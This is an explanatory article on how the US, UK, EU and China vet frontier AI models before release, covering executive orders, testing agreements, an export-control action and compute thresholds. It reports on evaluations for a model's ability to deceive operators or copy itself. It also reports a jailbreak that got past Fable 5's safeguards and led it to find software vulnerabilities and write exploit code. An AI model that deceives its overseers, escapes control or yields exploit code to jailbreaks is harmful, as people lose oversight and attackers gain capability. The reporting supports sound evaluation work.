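# How governments vet frontier AI models before release, and who writes the rules

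## What government vetting of AI models is and how it began

In government vetting of an AI model, or pre-deployment vetting, a government body or someone acting for one examines the model before its developer releases it. The practice began in 2023. It applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and in the United States and the United Kingdom it has been mostly voluntary for the companies that build them.

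### Frontier models and evaluations

A model in this sense is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training on text, images and other data until the system performs tasks well. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, though nobody built it specifically for any of these tasks, so developers do not fully know what a new model can do until somebody tries it. Which models count as "frontier" keeps changing, because the best model of one year is ordinary a year or two later. Lawmakers therefore have to set their own criteria, for instance the amount of computation used in training, the size of the developer or the model's measured ability.

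An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. Testers might give a model a replica of a company's computer network and record how far it breaks in, or request help with a dangerous pathogen in a hundred wordings and count the refusals. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for the institute's first tests: dual-use capabilities, such as hacking or biology skills that can help both attackers and legitimate users; effects on society, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of safeguards and security; and loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself without their help.

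Such tests can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If testers fail to get a model to write a working cyberattack, a better prompt or another week of work might still have succeeded. The UK government acknowledged this at the start, saying that its institute would not certify any system as "safe" and that evaluators might underestimate what a model can do.

One reason for governments to review models before release, rather than wait for harm and punish it, is that some releases are irreversible. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can switch it off, but attackers may have used it for weeks by then. A review before release also gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses that a model can find.

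The UK government gave further reasons why states should test AI models. In 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, with no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. The government also argued that national security tests require secret knowledge that only governments hold, and that ministers need to understand the technology to write sensible rules for it.

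Vetting models before release also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that government systems full of sensitive model details would attract attackers, and that a short review may miss the risks it is meant to find. President Trump has said he objects to "overly burdensome regulation" that stifles innovation. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Some harms also appear only once a model is in use. The UK government planned to study effects on society partly after release, from usage data and incident reports. The case for vetting before release is therefore strongest for abilities that someone could use to cause harm on the day of release, especially hacking,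 and weaker for slow, diffuse effects such as bias.

### Five forms of oversight

Politicians and journalists use "vetting", "testing" and "approval" loosely, so the same word can refer to quite different arrangements. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), for example, describes a framework for how the White House "will vet" models before release, though companies may decline to take part. To distinguish these arrangements, suppose that a company called Larkfield has finished training a model, Heron, and plans to release it on 1 March.

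Under a notification rule, Larkfield has to give the government information about Heron. In January, it might file a form stating that Heron exists, how much computation its training took and what the company's own tests found. Heron goes on sale on 1 March whether or not officials read the form. Notification can also follow a release, as when a law requires developers to report serious safety incidents.

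In voluntary testing, Larkfield chooses to give government evaluators access to Heron. They test the model and tell the company what they found. Larkfield may then fix the problems, postpone the launch or do neither. The British and American testing institutes work this way.

If testing were mandatory, Larkfield would break the law by releasing Heron untested. But the law might not require the model to pass, in which case Larkfield could publish poor results and still launch on 1 March. The law might also let the company run the test itself. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 as a US bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

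In an independent audit, an examiner outside both the government and Larkfield often studies the company as much as the model. Auditors would read Larkfield's plan for managing severe risks, inspect its test records and security, and judge whether the company had done what it promised. Audits can be compulsory or voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pledge under which each company should have an outside auditor assess its internal controls. The Accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes. The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*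 (2026).

Under licensing, Larkfield may not release Heron until an agency grants permission, and if the agency has not answered by 1 March, Larkfield must wait. Under the other four arrangements, the company chooses the release date unless another rule prevents it. Of the five, licensing is the one American officials have been most careful to disclaim. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026 to set up a voluntary review, expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing.

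The FRONTIER Act, the main bill on frontier safety before the US Congress, uses the word "licence" in a way that can easily mislead, because its licences are for auditors rather than AI developers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach, describes a market of competing verifiers whose licences the government could revoke for poor work. Larkfield would need a review by one of these independent verification organisations (IVOs) and would have to report incidents, but it would not need a government permit for Heron. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The release would be lawful until the Secretary acted, whereas a system that licensed models would prohibit release until somebody approved it.

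### From the 2023 commitments to the agreements of May 2026

In the United States, vetting began with voluntary promises by companies. On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted the commitments listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The first was internal and external security testing of AI systems before release, partly by independent experts. The list did not include government testing, a pass mark or penalties. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which calls the commitments a "bridge to government action".

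Britain was the first country to give the testing to a state body. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government had spent four months assembling a team of evaluators, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 2 November 2023 turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The launch closed an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first job was to prepare tests for the powerful models due the following year and run them before launch. Sunak said the public would no longer have to rely on companies "marking their own homework". According to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*, he also said that binding requirements would probably be needed later but that speed mattered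 more for now. The institute received no regulatory powers and no say over releases. By its third progress report, it had begun testing advanced systems before deployment. It is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and is part of the Cabinet Office.

The US AI Safety Institute followed from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes these as the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and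 Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The Congressional Research Service later identified gaps in the agreements, which did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. The testing agreements, which rested on the consent of two companies and an agency, remained in place, as did the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress had never formally authorised it. The new name omits "safety", as does the British institute's. The Congressional Research Service sees the American renaming as a real change in focus, from whether AI systems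 act on human values towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

Events in spring 2026 pushed the government further in that direction. Anthropic described its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as far ahead of other models in cybersecurity. This alarmed governments, banks and utilities, and News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that the episode raised doubts about whether existing oversight was adequate. Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The company had resisted Pentagon demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, and the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Because testing was voluntary, it depended on the cooperation of a company that was fighting the government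 in court.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the new administration's directives. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The administration had come in promising to remove AI rules, but it now had testing agreements with five of the leading American developers, still without a statute behind them. All but xAI had been among the seven companies that made the first commitments in 2023.

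### Regimes and proposals in December 2026

Four weeks after the CAISI agreements, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). On 3 August, the White House declared the resulting framework final without disclosing the document or its testing metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

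In the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, and then split it into 11 bills to suit the committees. They put the frontier safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which dates to 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As of September, none of the package had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

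The table lists the main American, British and European instruments.

| Name | Date | Issuing body | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary AI commitments | July and September 2023 | White House and 15 companies | Voluntary pledges; never law |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | President Biden | Rescinded 20 January 2025 |
| UK AISI | 2 November 2023 | UK government | Active; tests models but does not regulate |
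| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2024; code 2025 | European Union | Act binding; signing the code voluntary |
| CAISI testing agreements | August 2024; May 2026 | CAISI and five developers | Voluntary; 2024 agreements since renegotiated |
| State frontier safety laws | Enacted by September 2026 | California, New York and Illinois | State law; federal bills could displace them |
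| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | President Trump | In force; participation voluntary for developers |
| Great American AI Act | 4 June 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | Representative Obernolte and cosponsors | Bill under revision; not law |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | 3 August 2026 | White House | Voluntary; unpublished as of 10 September |
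| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | Bill in both chambers; not law |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six company leaders | Voluntary; no penalties |

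## What makes a review binding: agreements, pressure and law

Executive Order 14409 invites AI developers to submit their models for review and sets no penalty for refusing. Yet within four weeks of signing it, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline and had persuaded OpenAI to hold back a public launch. Companies therefore participate partly for reasons outside the text of the order.

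### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to set up the review. Defense acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role.

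Section 3(a) requires these agencies to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they decide how much a company learns. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can for a federal standard. Designation by itself puts no duty on the developer and only makes the model eligible for the arrangements in section 3(b).

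Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also work together to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that should have better access to such tools.

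Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) follows the text closely and places the 30 days before release to trusted partners, which usually happens some time before a public launch. Much of the press less carefully described the period as running up to the public launch. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, for example, refers to a review 30 days before release to the public.

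The two readings give officials access on different dates. Suppose that Larkfield plans to give Heron to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 February and to the public on 1 March. Officials could have the model from 30 January on the press reading, or from 2 January on the order's wording. On the order's wording, the banks and hospitals would then have four weeks to repair their systems before the public could use Heron. But officials would be testing an earlier version, and Larkfield might still change the model or its safeguards before March. The order gives the government at most 30 days for its first look but sets no limit on the partner stage, so the public could wait much longer.

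The order also does not require a developer to wait out the 30 days, or to hold back a model because evaluators have not finished, according to Tech Times. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The administration cites section 3(c) when critics accuse it of licensing AI. The clause begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" and then lists mandatory licensing, preclearance and permitting for new models. It stops officials from basing a licensing scheme on section 3, but it does not stop them from demanding a licence under another law, and section 5(a) expressly preserves the powers that agencies already have. The clause also gave up little presidential power because, according to an essay in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created a permit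 system without a statute.

Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If officials kept Heron for 50 days, Larkfield could stop cooperating, but it could not sue under the order to enforce the 30-day limit.

### The export-control order against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department demanded a licence under another law. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a few organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work in its Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model and that Fable has much stronger safeguards.

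On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

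Anthropic says the trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards (a jailbreak). The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code.

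Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government's account is less detailed. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at Commerce. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", a reference to reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the government's testers did not share the alarm the letter implied, at least by the end of the month.

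The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip shipments to particular Chinese customers, but never with this breadth. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

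Both grounds are open to challenge. The second concerns listed countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful whether using a chatbot involves an export at all, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But Fable users send prompts and get answers without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS itself wrote in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release of technology. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules, and that a bill before Congress would give the bureau this power.

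Commerce's most promising reply is that access to Fable might leak the technology through distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another. A foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable's abilities by asking it millions of questions, without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the regulations on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude that version. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, under which a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they help someone build a controlled item. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the models and did not mention particular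 answers.

On these arguments the order's legal basis looks weak, but that was of little help to Anthropic because the restriction took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, while a lawsuit takes months. Anthropic complied and negotiated, though Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. According to the letter granting this permission, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June Commerce removed the controls on both models. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick did so after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security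 risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more innocent coding requests than before. Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to major models and their safeguards, staff to work with them, computing power for their tests, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which further partners could have Mythos 5.

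Anthropic had already done what companies are expected to do under voluntary vetting. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours between them trying to break Fable's safeguards. The recall came three days after release. Cooperation had given Anthropic no assurance about what the government would do next, which weakens one of the main reasons a company might volunteer.

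### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

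OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 government-approved organisations, by the count in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders. It calls the restriction a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports.

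When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted". The official was legally correct, because no statute or order prevented OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But the company made its choice two weeks after the government shut down a rival's models by letter, and it could reasonably have feared the same.

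Kessler nearly confirmed that the fear was justified. Ami Bera, a Democrat on the House committee, asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer bypasses the route in the June order, and that the industry now knows this. The order itself contains no penalty, but Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, has linked one to it.

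Critics on both sides of American politics have concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the Anthropic and OpenAI cases had confirmed this. On the left, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the finished framework voluntary "in name only". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* gives more weight to the disclaimer in section 3(c), but observes that the same section creates a government benchmark for dangerous ability, which a mandatory regime would need.

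"Licensing" literally describes Anthropic's case, since for 18 days it needed a licence to serve foreign users. The word fits OpenAI's case less well, because the company acted on a request and nobody told it that a launch would be illegal. Both cases date from the weeks before the administration finished its framework in August. OpenAI has since submitted its Astra model for review, and Altman called the process "productive".

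If a developer refused review, the outcome would show whether the framework is really voluntary, which it would be if the company could still launch without trouble. CBS News reports that neither the companies nor the government have to disclose who took part or what the reviews found, so outsiders may never hear of a refusal. The framework itself was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

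### The September accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on a different kind of pressure, that of a public promise. The six companies that signed it with Trump are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. It does not provide for the government to test anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control, all of them inside the company or hired by it:

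- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including hacking, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find;
- an external auditor or evaluator who makes an independent assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

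The accord does not prescribe a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), but its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

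The accord had no deadlines for two months, until administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set those listed by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a process for keeping its models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls. The companies have agreed to hire the auditor, but they only "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the January deadline to review compliance.

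The deadlines make the promises easier to check, because by the new year a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. But a company that can't name one will not have broken any law, and the accord makes no one responsible for judging the quality of an auditor's work. The accord and the CAISI testing agreements also cover different sets of companies. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta signed the accord but is not among the five developers with CAISI agreements.

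### State, European and Chinese law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds legal duties to promises of this kind. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. By the time they launch a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

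The company decides much of what goes into the framework, as it does under the accord, but under the framework it can face a legal penalty for breaking its word. Suppose Larkfield's framework promises outside testing before every launch, and the company skips the tests for Heron. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That is a small sum for a company of Larkfield's size, but the breach would be a matter for a court as well as the press.

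New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to take a government test before releasing a model. Their laws require disclosure, but the company decides whether its own results are good enough to launch.

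Illinois has since enacted its own frontier safety law, SB 315. It is uncertain how long any of the state laws will remain in force. Ropes & Gray notes that Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state regulation of AI, and a federal statute could displace it. Congress is not close to a decision. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on the core of a federal law or on whether it should override state laws.

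The EU AI Act goes further than the American state laws because it makes testing compulsory. The requirement covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU's market. Their providers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025 to models new to the market. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

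The provider carries out or arranges these tests. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model itself, but the Act does not require providers to wait for the office's approval before selling a model. Companies can sign the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties by other means.

China requires companies to go through the state before they launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China but not models that a company uses only internally. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the cyberspace authorities. The company, or a firm it hires, performs the assessment and submits it to the provincial office of the Cyberspace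 Administration of China. Officials examine the filing and can question the model themselves. In practice, companies wait for the filing to go through before launching to the public, so the procedure works much like a licence.

The Chinese assessment mainly tests for forbidden or harmful content. In February 2024 a national standards committee issued a technical document listing 31 risks, ranging from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of people's rights. Companies had to sample at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96 per cent acceptable. They also had to put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and get acceptable answers to 90 per cent. The model had to refuse 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, and another set checked that it did not refuse too many harmless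 ones. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

China thus has the most binding review of any of these governments, but its purpose overlaps only slightly with that of the American review. A model could pass China's review by avoiding political topics and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cites China as a warning. Once a company needs a government's approval to earn revenue, the institute argues, the government can demand concessions unrelated to security, including limits on speech. There is no evidence in the Anthropic or OpenAI cases that officials made such demands, but the concern is that the same leverage would allow them to.

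### The case for and against voluntary review

Supporters of voluntary review can argue first that it is faster to set up. The Trump administration had a framework two months after the June order. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it will take effect a year and a half later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not fine the provider of a general-purpose model until August 2026. In that time, companies released several generations of models. But a statute can require companies to submit models and let an agency update the tests. And the fastest government action of the summer, the letter to Anthropic three days after the launch, relied entirely on compulsory powers.

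Voluntary review may also get evaluators better information, because they learn more when a company's engineers explain how the safeguards work, as OpenAI's did in Washington, than when its lawyers provide only the minimum. The best evidence is Anthropic's nearly two years of testing with the US government before June 2026, because the company was then under no threat of export controls. Its longer list of commitments is harder to interpret because Anthropic published it on the day the controls ended. The Congressional Research Service sees closer security collaboration as the benefit for companies and probing questions about training data and model design as the drawback.

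A third advantage is that officials can treat each model differently, as they did when they let infrastructure defenders have Mythos 5 back while Fable stayed offline. But the same flexibility allows favouritism. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was suing the administration over a separate matter when the June letter arrived, and Just Security reported speculation that officials had singled it out. No public evidence establishes that motive, and Kessler attributed the decision to the risk. But without published reasons, the government cannot easily show that it would have treated another company the same way.

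The standard objection to voluntary review is that it leaves gaps. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer might decline to take part, or the criteria might leave out important models. Defenders can answer that only a handful of American companies build the most advanced models and that most of them already cooperate. Ropes & Gray adds that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected practice once most of an industry has joined, so a company that stays out risks informal pressure and damage to its reputation. This pressure works best on large American firms that sell to the government or fear its export controls, and would have little effect on a foreign developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

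The lack of any appeal is a harder objection to answer. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, but in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) she objects that the government has reserved the right to do as it likes. She proposes a maximum period for review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. Each review would end in one of a short list of decisions, with a written explanation and a right of appeal to another authority.

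De Mooy uses the history of encryption to answer the argument that national security requires secrecy. For decades the US government published the key lengths at which export controls applied, so companies could tell whether their products were covered, but it kept its own assessment methods classified. When a Republican congressman raised the balance between rules and enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

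The informal process also makes it harder for companies to challenge the government in court. A business that receives an order can do so, as Anthropic's customer did in June, but OpenAI had received only a request, so it had no decision to appeal. A statute could give the government a firm power to delay a release and give the company a deadline, written reasons and the right to go to court. Anthropic asked for something close to this on the night it switched Fable off, when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it did so through a fair and transparent statutory process.

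## Which models must be reviewed

Governments vet only a small fraction of the AI models that companies build. Lawmakers want to cover the models that could cause the most harm, but none of the usual criteria (training compute, measured capability and developer size) directly measures potential harm.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Most of it has traditionally gone into pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. A common approximation for that stage is:

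training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. During training, calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

Suppose Heron has 300 billion parameters and Larkfield trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so Heron would be covered in Europe. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 set the threshold at 10^26, so Larkfield could almost triple the training compute before either applied.

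Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that it is also a fair guide to a model's capabilities and risks. Caputo (2025) adds that large runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, and that the size of a run roughly predicts the model's capabilities. But this reasoning depends on developers improving their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, and they have since found other ways. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. If the earlier trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations.

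The strongest evidence against the 10^26 line came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report on the article, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that these included models that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. A 10^26 rule would therefore have missed some of the year's most capable models.

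The gap will probably widen, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of this change by putting 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then modelled the relation between capability and compute as:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six a year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

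If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations this year could be matched next year with about 1.7 × 10^25. Heron, at 3.6 × 10^25, would then be more capable than a model the law covers today, but the law would still not cover it. The 10^26 figure goes back to Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. If efficiency has improved at the same rate since then, matching what a run of that size could have produced in 2023 now takes about 5 × 10^23 operations.

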